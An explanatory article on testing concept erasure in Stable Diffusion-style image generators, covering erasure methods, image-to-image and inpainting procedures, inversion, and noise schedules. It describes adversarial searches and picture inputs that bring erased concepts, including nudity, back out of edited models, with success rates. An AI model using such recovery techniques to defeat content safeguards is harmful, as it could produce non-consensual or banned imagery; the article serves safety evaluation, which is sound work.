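# Image-to-image and inpainting tests of concept erasure in image generators

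## What is concept erasure, and why test it with pictures?

Concept erasure alters a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. The concept may be an object such as a garbage truck, a painter's style, a particular person's face, or a kind of content such as nudity. The original model is the generator before this change, and the erased model is the result. Most published methods start from Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models whose developers released the code and the weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training.

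Researchers began editing weights because of that release. A filter that blocks unwanted pictures after they are generated is easy to add, but anyone who has the code can delete it. Cleaning the training data and retraining the model takes a lot of computing and works only in part. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data at 150,000 GPU-hours. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a detector still found exposed body parts in 417 of version 2.0's pictures, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Editing the weights takes little computing by comparison, and the edit is included in every copy of the model.

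Testers usually check such an edit by giving the erased model a text prompt, such as "garbage truck", and running a classifier on the output. A smaller group of tests supplies a picture instead. An image-to-image test adds some noise to a photograph of a truck and has the model remove it, while an inpainting test cuts out a region of the photograph and has the model fill the gap. If the truck reappears, the model may have reproduced what was left of it in the supplied image (copying), or it may have added features that the input no longer contained (recovery). Only recovery is evidence that the knowledge survived the edit.

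### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model starts from pure static and removes noise from it, a little at a time, until a picture remains. Training runs the other way. The developer takes a finished picture x_0 and mixes random noise ε into it at one of many levels, numbered by the timestep t. Das, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, give the mixing rule in its usual form:

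x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ᾱ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer fixes in advance for each timestep, and it falls as t rises. At ᾱ_t = 0.64 the noisy picture is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. At ᾱ_t = 0.01 the original has a weight of 0.1 and the noise a weight of about 0.995, and a viewer would see mostly static. The original's weight shrinks gradually, so a tester who gives the model a noisy picture instead of pure noise is still giving it some of the original.

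The network, a U-Net, receives x_t and the timestep and returns an estimate of ε. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the noise the developer added. To make a new picture, the program draws random noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, subtracts part of that estimate and repeats, often for about 50 rounds. The early rounds settle the general layout and the later ones the details, so a portrait begins as a vague face that could be anyone's. What the network has learned about garbage trucks lies in how it separates the truck from the noise when the input contains a half-formed truck, because it keeps no separate store of pictures.

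Stable Diffusion does all this on a latent, a compressed numerical form of the picture, because working on the full grid of pixels would take far more computation. An encoder turns the picture into a latent z, the noising formula uses z in place of x, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. A user's photograph goes through the same encoder. Once noised, its latent is the same kind of input as one the model has partly denoised itself.

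A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding c, a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, which the U-Net reads through its cross-attention layers. There, two matrices, W_k and W_v, convert the embedding into keys (W_k·c) and values (W_v·c). Each patch of the picture has a query, and it takes in the values of the words whose keys best match that query. Other layers do not read the prompt directly. Self-attention layers, for example, pass information between patches of the picture. Gandikota and colleagues compared how two similar car pictures were generated from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention contributed in both cases.

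One more formula governs how strongly the words steer. At each round the network makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The estimate without words is the unconditional prediction, and classifier-free guidance combines the two:

guided estimate = ε(z_t, t) + w · [ε(z_t, c, t) − ε(z_t, t)]

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction, and a weight w greater than 1 exaggerates it. With an empty prompt, this term is zero and only the unconditional prediction remains. Starting from pure noise, that prediction leads to an arbitrary picture, but if the starting latent contains a half-visible truck, the original model can bring out the truck without being prompted for one.

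### The methods that the tests examine

Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), flips the sign in the guidance formula. A frozen copy of the original model computes one estimate with the concept's name and one without it. Training then pushes the erased model's estimate for the name towards the unconditional estimate minus the difference made by the name. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes only the other layers of the U-Net. Both versions use text as the training signal. The developer supplies the concept's name, and the model generates the half-finished pictures used in training. The paper recommends ESD-x for painters, because erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also altered the styles of other artists. It recommends ESD-u for nudity, which should not appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

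Unified Concept Editing (UCE) dispenses with training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solve for new matrices W_k and W_v in a single algebraic step that minimises

Σ ‖W·c_i − W_old·c_i*‖² + Σ ‖W·c_j − W_old·c_j‖²

The first sum runs over the names to erase and moves the output for each name c_i to the original output for a substitute c_i*, such as "art" for a painter's name, or the empty text. The second sum preserves the outputs for a list of other concepts. The training signal consists of text embeddings and includes no pictures. If the substitute is the empty text, the bracket in the guidance formula shrinks towards zero for the erased name, and the model falls back on its unconditional prediction. No term in the objective removes the concept from that prediction.

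RECE, from Gong, Chen and colleagues' *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), builds on UCE. It computes, in closed form, an embedding c′ that makes the edited matrices produce what the concept's name produced before the edit. It then erases c′ with the UCE formula. RECE repeats this process for three rounds for unsafe content, but runs only one round for styles. It changes the same two matrices as UCE, uses only text embeddings, and takes about three seconds.

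*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) erases up to 100 concepts at once, using both text and images. It first makes a closed-form edit that changes how the model handles the words around the concept's name. If the target is "airplane", the rest of the prompt gets the keys and values it would have had with "sky" in place of "airplane". For each concept, it then trains a LoRA module, a small correction to a large weight matrix, on eight pictures from the original model. Segmentation software marks the object in each picture, and training suppresses the attention between the concept's name and the marked region. Both steps change only W_k and W_v. Training concentrates on the less noisy timesteps and leaves the early rounds of generation largely alone, so that erasing one celebrity does not affect other people with the same first name.

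To make a task vector, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, fine-tune the U-Net on pictures of the concept so that it produces more of it, and record how far each weight moved. They then subtract a multiple of that movement from the original weights. The edit can change the whole U-Net, but the paper also offers a version that changes only some of the weights and does less damage elsewhere. Moderator, as Das and colleagues describe it, works the same way. It overfits the U-Net to examples of the unwanted concept, then subtracts the scaled change.

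*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different group than MACE, includes the two remaining methods, gradient ascent and STEREO, in its comparison. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the noise-prediction error instead of lowering it. It uses both images and text, in the form of 500 generated pictures of the concept and their prompts. The group stopped after at most 60 steps because longer runs degrade the model in general. STEREO first searches for adversarial prompts, inputs that still bring the concept back, and then fine-tunes the model against them while trying to preserve the rest, so its signal includes at least text. The paper does not specify which layers either method changes.

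ESD-x, UCE, RECE and MACE thus change only the cross-attention layers. The layers that pass information between patches of the picture stay as they were in the original model, which bears directly on picture tests. Recent work still draws on these methods. *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends the UCE formula so that it yields sparse matrices. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline but rules out MACE for autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece, because MACE depends on the denoising schedule of a diffusion model.

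### What a text-only test leaves open

The methods appear to work well on ordinary prompts. Gong and colleagues ran the same 4,703-prompt benchmark and counted 646 exposed body parts in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. Such a drop is hard to interpret because, as Lu and colleagues point out in their comparison, a diffusion model returns a coherent picture even when given a string of random letters. A model that produces a landscape when asked for a dog may have lost the ability to depict dogs, or only the connection between the word and the animal.

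Many inputs besides a concept's name can make a generator draw it. In the MACE paper, Lu and colleagues took a prompt for a puppy, replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, and still got a puppy, because the text encoder spreads each word's meaning over its neighbours. Pham and colleagues searched for embeddings at various distances from "Van Gogh" and found that a model treated with the erasure method ESD still painted in his style when the embedding was far from the name. They also built a toy generator of handwritten digits whose prompts were just eight numbers, so they could search nearly all possible prompts on a grid, which is rarely possible. After they fine-tuned the model to draw other digits when given the label for zero, it still drew zeros with high probability under other prompts. Subtracting a task vector lowered that probability more evenly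 across prompts. The toy model's results don't prove anything about Stable Diffusion.

Lu and colleagues measured the gap for seven methods, averaging over erasures of everyday objects and painting styles. Besides plain prompts, they used Textual Inversion, which optimises a new "word" in the embedding space until the model produces the erased concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for a prompt that produces it. The first three columns below show the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows the percentage in which it recognised an unerased concept that the prompt called for.

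| Method | Plain prompt | Textual Inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 52.2 |

With plain prompts, all seven methods score within five points of each other, but with Textual Inversion their scores spread over seventy points, so a test using only plain prompts would hide most of the difference between methods. Gradient ascent and STEREO resist the searches best, but they also lose much of their ability to draw other things, so their low scores can partly reflect a general decline in drawing ability. Textual Inversion learns its new word from pictures of the concept, in this case 100. Its inventors designed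 it to let a frozen model depict something new, so a high score reflects both what the weights retained and what the search added through the new word.

These searches vary only the text embedding, and generation still starts from random noise. A supplied picture changes the other input, the latent, so it affects layers that a cross-attention edit leaves unchanged. A model with trucks erased could therefore pass every test in the table and still complete a half-visible truck in a supplied picture.

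### Pictures in use, and in law

Users already routinely supply pictures to image generators. Das and colleagues note that providers of text-to-image models now sell editing as a service, in which the user uploads an image, describes a change in words and gets the altered image back. The same underlying network often handles both text requests and edits, so a provider that has erased a concept for text requests may assume that the editor is protected too. Das and colleagues accept that premise and base a test on it. They argue that if the concept has really gone from the shared network, the network should not produce it under any circumstances, including when the input is a picture of it. This standard is severe, because a program that only sharpened photographs would fail it without containing any knowledge of what was in them. But it fairly describes what a provider needs to worry about,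 since the person in an uploaded photograph has little interest in whether their likeness came from the model's training or was copied from the upload.

European law will soon give providers another reason to test. From 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) will prohibit the marketing or use of AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The ban applies to providers if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. It applies to those who deploy a system if they use it to produce such material.

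The ban covers manipulation as well as generation, so it applies to edits of uploaded photographs. The recitals' examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training and content filters. Concept erasure is not among them, but the list is open-ended. The safeguards a provider chooses must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of banned output, taking foreseeable misuse into account. If an editing service relied on erasure, a good score on typed prompts would be weak evidence that it met this standard.

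## How does a generator rebuild a supplied picture?

An editing program can pass a photograph to a diffusion model by adding noise to the whole picture, by hiding a region for the model to fill, or by computing the noise from which the model would have generated that picture. These procedures leave very different amounts of the photograph in the model's input. If a model still produces a church after a developer has erased churches from it, a tester needs to know which procedure the program used, and at what setting, to decide whether the model copied the church from the photograph or generated it from what remained of the erased concept.

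### Adding noise and removing it again

Image-to-image generation began as a way to turn crude paintings into realistic pictures. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) used diffusion models that worked directly on pixels and took no text prompt. Each model was trained on one kind of picture, such as bedrooms, churches or faces. The user supplied a guide, for instance a church painted in a few flat colours. The program mixed random noise into the guide up to an intermediate time t₀, then ran ordinary denoising from t₀ down to zero. The noise hid the flat brushwork but left the rough layout, and the model filled in realistic detail to match. The method needs no retraining because a noised guide is much like a half-finished generation.

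The value of t₀ determines how closely the output follows the guide. At t₀ = 0 the output is the guide itself, and at t₀ = 1 it is a random picture unrelated to the guide. In between, the output becomes more realistic and less faithful as t₀ rises. Meng and colleagues found that values from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable guides, while a blank white guide needed more noise because no realistic picture is close to it.

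In one of their experiments, a model trained on churches turned simulated paintings of churches, with between 3 and 50 colours, into photographs. On a measure of realism where lower is better, the results scored 0.0233 with 3 colours and 0.0126 with 50, compared with 0.0379 and 0.0307 for the better of two older methods. The distance between painting and output hardly changed (36.0 with 3 colours, 37.4 with 50). A three-colour painting contains no masonry or window tracery, so any such detail in the output came from the model, and picture tests of erasure are meant to detect this kind of contribution.

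The paper also proves a limit on how far the output can stray from the guide. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖guide − output‖² ≤ σ²(t₀) · (C·σ²(t₀) + d + 2√(−d·log δ) − 2·log δ)

Here σ(t₀) is the size of the added noise, d is the number of values in the picture, and C is an upper limit on the squared size of the network's output. The right-hand side shrinks to zero along with the noise. The bound can be loose, since C may be large, but it does not depend on what the training pictures showed. With little enough noise, the output picture therefore stays close to a supplied picture of a church for any network that satisfies the limit C, including one that never learned what a church looks like.

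### From denoising strength to a starting step

Stable Diffusion adds an encoder before this procedure, a decoder after it and a text prompt throughout. *Image-to-image*, a Hugging Face documentation page for the open-source library Diffusers, credits SDEdit with the mechanism. The user sets the denoising strength s instead of t₀. It ranges from 0 to 1 and defaults to 0.8. S is the number of denoising steps in a full generation, 50 by default.

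The program turns these two numbers into a starting point by working out how many steps to leave out. In Hugging Face's *pipeline newbie img2img*, a file of code that follows the Diffusers pattern, the rule is:

steps to skip = int(max(S − min(S·s, S), 0))

The function int drops any fraction from the result. The program skips that many steps at the noisy end of the schedule, adds noise to the latent at the level where the remaining steps begin, and runs them. With S = 50 and s = 0.8, it skips 10 steps and runs 40. MindSpore Lab gives the same example in its version of the Diffusers guide. With s = 0.25, the rule gives 12.5 steps to run and 37.5 to skip. The program rounds the skipped steps down to 37, so it runs 13. Implementations differ slightly. In a walkthrough of the code, McCormick (2022) noted an offset that raised the usual 40 steps to 41.

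Strength is a position in a schedule, and the share of noise at that position depends on the schedule's design, so a strength of 0.5 doesn't mean a latent that is half picture and half noise. At s = 0.8, the model starts from roughly the same noise level whether it takes 40 steps (S = 50) or 80 smaller ones (S = 100), so a larger S doesn't hide more of the photograph.

According to Hugging Face's documentation, a strength of 1 "essentially ignores" the image, but McCormick warns that this setting is commonly misunderstood. A faint trace of the picture remains if the program still mixes the latent with noise by the usual formula and the final ᾱ_t is slightly above zero.

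For example, a tester might give a photograph of a church under a plain sky, 512 pixels square, to a model with churches erased. The tester sets S = 50 and s = 0.6 and types "a photograph of a building".

1. The encoder receives the photograph and compresses its 786,432 colour values into a latent of 16,384 numbers.
2. The program skips 20 steps and mixes the latent with random noise, starting near timestep 600 of the 1,000 used in training.
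3. The U-Net receives the noisy latent, the timestep and the prompt's embedding, then the same latent with an empty prompt, and the program combines the two noise estimates by guidance.
4. The program removes part of the estimated noise and returns the result to the U-Net, for 30 steps in all.
5. The decoder receives the finished latent and turns it into pixels.

The U-Net receives the photograph only as a noisy latent at its first step, and after that it works on its own partly denoised result. The input doesn't include the word "church", so an edit tied to that word has little to act on, but the noisy latent may still contain the outline of a nave and a tower.

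### Filling a region with an ordinary model

For inpainting, let the mask, which marks the region to fill, cover the church's tower. The simplest design uses an ordinary generator, one that nobody has trained for the task, and corrects its work after every step. The standard reference is Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*. Their procedure starts the whole picture from pure noise and lets the model denoise all of it. After each step, the program discards what the model made outside the mask and puts the real photograph there, with noise added to match the current level:

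known part = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε

x_{t−1} = M · (known part) + (1 − M) · (model's output)

M equals 1 where the photograph stays and 0 over the tower. The known and generated parts must have the same noise level because the network receives a single timestep for the whole picture. Lugmayr and colleagues' printed formula gives the known part the noise level for t instead of t − 1. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which applies RePaint to dead regions in particle-detector readings, uses the matching level shown above.

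The model receives the nave, the roof and the sky, but no part of the tower. At each step it has to continue these surroundings into the gap. If it paints a tower, it does so based on the surroundings and supplies the tower's form itself.

The basic procedure often fails even when the model has every ability it needs. Lugmayr and colleagues tried it on a photograph of a dog and got a patch of fur that matched the coat but made no sense as part of the animal. They explain that the program inserts the known pixels without accounting for what the model has just generated. At the next step the model adjusts the picture to reconcile the two parts, but the program then inserts known pixels again, which creates a new mismatch, and the later steps are too small to repair large errors. Their remedy, resampling, adds noise to the combined picture to return it to an earlier noise level, denoises it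 again, and repeats this several times before moving on. The benefit levelled off at about ten repetitions.

Resampling is slow. *Score-based diffusion models for accurate crystal-structure inpainting and reconstruction of hydrogen positions* (2026) calculates that one published setting takes 961 steps, compared with 200 for plain denoising. A tester who leaves out resampling to save time may get grey stone texture where the tower should be, and could mistake a fault in the procedure for successful erasure. Running the original model with the same mask and number of repetitions would reveal the mistake.

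### What lies under the mask

The original content of the editable region sometimes stays in the input. Meng and colleagues had already described a masked form of SDEdit that adds noise to the entire picture, lets the model change only the editable region, and resets the rest at every step, as RePaint does. The editable region therefore starts as a noisy version of its original content. Lugmayr and colleagues consider this unsuitable for inpainting, since the new content should depend only on the pixels outside the mask. It makes sense for an editing tool, because a user restyling a tower may want to keep its shape.

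Software for Stable Diffusion has used both starting points. In one inpainting script on Hugging Face, the strength setting selects a timestep, and the program adds noise to the full latent of the photograph, including the tower. In a similar script there, the main loop then overwrites the known region after each step. In the forum thread *Why StableDiffusionInpaintPipeline do not provide the "strength" parameter?*, bernie40916 linked to a bug report that an inpainting example was using data from the masked parts even at strength 1.

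A later change to Diffusers made the inpainting function's starting point depend on the strength setting, according to the commit message in SemanticDiff's *Adding 'strength' parameter to StableDiffusionInpaintingPipeline*. At strength 1, the default at the time of the change, the function starts from purely random noise. At any lower strength, it encodes the original picture and adds the corresponding amount of noise, as the image-to-image function does.

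In the church example at a strength of 0.6, therefore, the tower is still in the model's input under the mask, with as much noise over it as in the image-to-image example. The mask determines only where the model may repaint. A tower in the output could be a copy, and a viewer who saw only the photograph with a blank hole could not tell. At strength 1 with a purely random start, the model cannot copy the tower from under the mask, and only the surroundings can suggest one. An inpainting result is hard to interpret unless the tester reports the strength and how the program fills the masked region at the start.

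### Models trained for inpainting

A dedicated inpainting model receives the unmasked part of the picture as a separate input, so the program does not need to overwrite anything between steps. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, included inpainting among its tasks. An ordinary Stable Diffusion U-Net has four input channels for the noisy latent. The model card for Stable Diffusion Inpainting on Hugging Face lists five more, four for the encoded photograph with the masked region removed and one for the mask. SemanticDiff's *Add inpainting training and sampling support for SD1.5 and SDXL* describes the same nine-channel input for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL.

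The table follows the church photograph through both designs, again with the tower masked.

| Stage | Ordinary model | Dedicated inpainting model |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The encoder receives the whole photograph | The encoder receives a copy with the tower blanked out, and also the whole photograph if s is below 1 |
| First step | The U-Net receives the noisy latent, the timestep and the prompt | The U-Net receives the same inputs, plus the mask and the latent of the blanked copy |
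| Later steps | The program replaces everything outside the tower with a noised copy of the photograph | The program keeps the model's own result and supplies the mask and blanked copy again |
| Decoding | The decoder receives the combined latent | The decoder receives a latent that the model produced throughout |

Dedicated inpainting models need considerable additional training. According to its model card, Stable Diffusion Inpainting started from the weights of version 1.2 and was trained for 595,000 regular steps, then 440,000 inpainting steps. Its successor, according to Stability AI's *stable diffusion 2 inpainting*, started from a base version of Stable Diffusion 2 and was trained for another 200,000 steps. In both cases, the weights for the extra channels began at zero, so the network initially behaved like an ordinary one and learned to use the mask during training.

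The inpainting model is therefore a separate set of weights. If a developer erases churches from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, the public inpainting model does not change, so testing it would not test the erasure. The developer can apply the same method directly to the inpainting model. A closed-form edit such as UCE, for example, needs only the cross-attention matrices, which that model also has. But this produces a second erased model, and a good score for the text-to-image version does not apply to it. Erasing first and then training for inpainting is riskier still, because long training on captioned pictures that include churches could teach the concept again.

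The inpainting function in Diffusers accepts both dedicated inpainting models and ordinary text-to-image models. Hugging Face recommends the dedicated models but notes that ordinary ones also work, perhaps less well. A test report that names only the function therefore leaves unclear which kind was tested.

The two kinds of model also fail in different ways. In a comparison in Hugging Face's *Inpainting*, a guide to the same library, the ordinary model left a visible outline around the repainted area, while the dedicated model blended it in more naturally. But the dedicated model is more likely to change the picture outside the mask, and the guide offers a function that pastes the original pixels back. Once the original pixels are back, a classifier that examines the whole picture may respond to the untouched nave, whatever the model painted in place of the tower.

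### Computing the noise instead of drawing it

SDEdit and both inpainting designs draw their noise at random, so the noise holds no information about the photograph. Inversion, as Das and colleagues define it, instead finds the noisy latent z_T from which the sampling procedure would reconstruct the given picture. Their paper uses "image-to-image" for editing systems built on inversion and treats SDEdit as a separate family, while Diffusers uses the term for SDEdit.

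A common form reverses DDIM, a sampling method with no random element once it has its starting noise. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, a benchmark for erasure methods, give the step from one noise level to the next:

z_{t+1} = √(ᾱ_{t+1}/ᾱ_t) · (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) + √(1 − ᾱ_{t+1}) · ε̂

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise in z_t. The bracket subtracts that noise to leave a scaled estimate of the clean picture, and the last term adds the same noise back at a slightly higher level. Repeating this step turns the photograph into something close to static, and running DDIM forwards from there leads back to the photograph. Weng and colleagues contrast this with SDEdit, where random noise may overwrite details or change what an object is. They argue that an inverted latent inherently preserves information about the concept.

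The reversal is approximate because an exact one would need the network's estimate at z_{t+1}, which the program has not yet computed. The program uses the estimate at z_t instead. *Eta Inversion* (2024) reports that the resulting error is negligible at a guidance weight of 1 but builds up considerably at 7.5, a typical value for Stable Diffusion. The reconstructed picture then differs from the source, and the computed noise no longer has the statistics of random noise.

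Even without strong guidance, an inverted latent can differ from random noise in ways that follow the picture's layout. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) found in *There and Back Again* that the noise varies less where the picture is smooth, as in a plain sky. In the church photograph, the sky could leave a patch of less varied noise that ends at the roofline. The researchers traced the pattern to the first inversion steps, and it disappeared when they replaced those steps with ordinary random noising. A fully inverted latent can therefore give the model more of the supplied picture than random noising at the same level would, even though it looks like static.

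The result also depends on which model performs the inversion. Weng and colleagues test two arrangements. In one, the erased model both inverts the picture and regenerates it. In the other, an unerased model with the same architecture inverts the picture and the erased model regenerates it. When one model does both under the same prompt, the backward and forward steps nearly cancel if the noise estimates change little from one level to the next, even if those estimates reflect no knowledge of churches. When the unerased model inverts and the erased model regenerates, their estimates can differ, and the output may drift away from the photograph.

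The cancellation becomes exact in DDPM inversion, the version that Das and colleagues use. DDPM sampling adds fresh noise at every step, so the program has to find a whole series of noise maps as well as a starting latent. *LEDITS* (2023) gives the sampling step as

z_{t−1} = μ̂_t(z_t) + σ_t · n_t

where μ̂_t is the network's prediction, σ_t a fixed scale and n_t the noise map. The program first makes noisy versions of the photograph at every level, then solves the equation for each n_t. *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (2023), which introduced this procedure, reports that the maps reconstruct the picture perfectly, and that they neither follow the standard normal distribution nor vary independently from step to step.

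The reconstruction is exact because the program chooses n_t to make up for any error in the network's prediction. Suppose one value in z_{t−1} should be 0.5, the network predicts 0.2, and σ_t is 0.1. The program sets n_t to 3, and the replay returns 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5. If a much worse network predicted −0.4, the program would set n_t to 9, and the replay would again return 0.5. Even a network with random weights recovers the latent, as long as σ_t is above zero and the same network, under the same prompt, is used both to compute the noise and to run the replay. If erasure had damaged the model's ability to predict churches, the damage would change the size of the noise maps but not the reconstructed church.

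## How does denoising strength separate copying from recovery?

Random noising, unlike exact inversion, leaves less of the church in the input image in the latent as denoising strength rises. A tester who knows how much remains at each strength can judge whether a model could have copied what it returned.

### How much of the picture remains

Stable Diffusion 1 has 1,000 noise levels. Each timestep mixes in a little fresh noise with variance β_t, and Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, give the schedule as

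β_t = (√0.00085 · (1 − i) + √0.012 · i)², where i = (t − 1)/999

The square roots of β therefore rise in even steps, from 0.029 at the first timestep to 0.110 at the last. The number ᾱ_t in the noising formula is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to timestep t. For the first 500 timesteps the product is 0.278, and its square root, 0.53, is the picture's coefficient in the mixture. If strength is a position in the schedule, so that 0.5 means timestep 500, the same calculation gives these values:

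| Strength | Picture's coefficient, √ᾱ | Noise's coefficient, √(1 − ᾱ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The coefficients on the picture and the noise are equal near a strength of 0.35. At 0.8, the default in Diffusers, the noise coefficient is five times as large as the picture coefficient.

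Some programs start lower in the schedule than the table assumes. Lin and colleagues list the timesteps that the official DDIM code uses for ten steps: 901, 801 and so on down to 1. An image-to-image program with that spacing would begin at timestep 701 for a strength of 0.8, where the picture's coefficient is 0.29 instead of 0.19. With 50 steps the difference nearly disappears (0.21 instead of 0.19). Two tests at the same nominal strength can therefore give the model different amounts of the picture if one uses very few steps.

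A trace of the picture remains even at the last timestep, where Lin and colleagues calculate the mixture as

x_1000 = 0.068265 · x_0 + 0.997667 · ε

During training the network received inputs of this kind and learned to read the average value of each latent channel from the trace. Lin and colleagues noticed this because Stable Diffusion returns pictures of medium brightness even when the prompt asks for a solid black background. Generation from text starts from pure noise, whose average is close to zero, and the network treats that average as a sign of medium brightness. After they rescaled the schedule to end in pure noise and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on it, along with some related changes, the model could produce very dark and very bright pictures. In an image-to-image test at strength 1, a program that still mixes in the photograph therefore passes the photograph's overall colour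 and brightness to a network that has learned to use them, while a program that starts from purely random noise passes on nothing from the photograph.

### Why layout outlasts detail

Random noise tends to cancel out when averaged over an area, while a patch of consistent colour does not. Suppose the latent values of a church tower differ from those of the sky by one unit. At a strength of 0.8, that difference shrinks to 0.19, under noise of 0.98, so no single latent value reveals the tower. But averaging the 256 values in a 16 by 16 patch, which covers 128 by 128 pixels of the photograph, divides the noise by 16, to about 0.06. The difference between tower and sky is then about three times the noise. A carving that occupies one or two latent values stays hidden, because averaging so few values barely reduces the noise.

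At strength 1, the same patch has a contrast of 0.068 against an averaged noise of 0.062, so the outline of the tower is barely detectable. The mean of a whole 64 by 64 channel is still detectable because its noise falls to 0.016. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the overall mean of each channel remains after noising.

Developers of a later generator had to add far more noise to remove the trace. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes a model that works at 832 by 1,216 pixels and puts the noise needed to remove it at about 136 to 317 times the scale of the picture. The last timestep of Stable Diffusion 1 reaches only about 15 times. The averaging argument predicts a figure similar to the paper's. A picture of that size has 15,808 latent values per channel, so averaging divides the noise by about 126, and only noise stronger than about 126 units would hide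 a shift of one unit.

### Where the class of a picture changes

The output depends on the network as well as on the input that the arithmetic describes. Meng and colleagues charted SDEdit's trade-off between realism and faithfulness, measuring faithfulness by the squared pixel distance between guide and output. They also found that one value of t₀ worked well for all reasonable guides in a task, even though the best value could differ from guide to guide.

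Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether a concept has been copied, however. Moving a church slightly to the left produces a large pixel distance even though the image still shows a church, while replacing it with a town hall of the same outline produces a small one. A test of erasure needs to measure the noise level at which the output stops belonging to the same class as the input.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, measured this on an unerased model. They added noise up to a chosen timestep to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, and had a diffusion model trained on ImageNet remove it. The model worked on pixels and received no prompt or class label. They ran each original photograph and its new version through an image classifier and compared the results at each layer. Early layers respond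 to simple local features, and the final layer scores the classes.

At low noise, only local features changed and the class stayed the same. Around the middle of the schedule, similarity at the final layer dropped sharply because the model began returning images of a different class. Similarity at the early layers changed gradually throughout, and after the drop it was higher than at any other layer. In one example, a leopard became a wolf with much the same eyes, nose and ears. In another, a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

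Sclocchi and his co-authors found that simple features could outlast the class, which contradicts part of an older account. Ho and colleagues, who first ran such experiments in 2020, had concluded from individual pictures that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features. In a follow-up, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues treat the two accounts as complementary. Coarse patterns of light and colour survive longest in the pixels, but a feature low in the hierarchy of meaning can be a part such as an eye, which the model can build into a different animal.

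A simplified mathematical model explains why the class changes so abruptly. In it, a class symbol expands into a pair of parts, each part into a pair of smaller parts, and so on down to the visible symbols. In one of the versions Sclocchi and colleagues simulate, there are 32 symbols at every level, and each can expand into any of 8 pairs. Only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs are therefore legal, and a denoiser that knows the rules can use a readable symbol to correct its damaged neighbour. Let p be the average probability it gives to the right symbol at one level. Working from the visible symbols upwards, the probability p′ at the next level is approximately

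p′ = [p^s + f · (m − 1)/(mv − 1) · (1 − p^s)] / [p^s + f · (1 − p^s)]

Here v = 32 is the number of symbols, m = 8 the number of expansions, s = 2 the size of a group, and f = m/v^(s−1) = 0.25 the fraction of legal groups. With these values, the formula has a threshold near p = 0.29. After ten levels, p rises to 0.97 if it starts at 0.35, but falls to 0.03, the chance level for 32 classes, if it starts at 0.25. A small increase in noise can therefore take the denoiser from almost always identifying the class to doing no better than chance. The threshold corresponds to 0.73 on the model's noise scale of 0 to 1, and in later simulations by Sclocchi and colleagues with the same v, m and s, the transition occurs at about 0.74.

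The correction depends on knowing the rules, so by analogy, a network that never learned which parts make up a church should lose the church at a lower noise level than one that did. Neither paper tested a network missing a class. If the analogy holds, then at some range of strengths the input contains enough of a church for a network that learned those parts to recover it, but too little for one that didn't. A test of erasure should check for recovery in that range.

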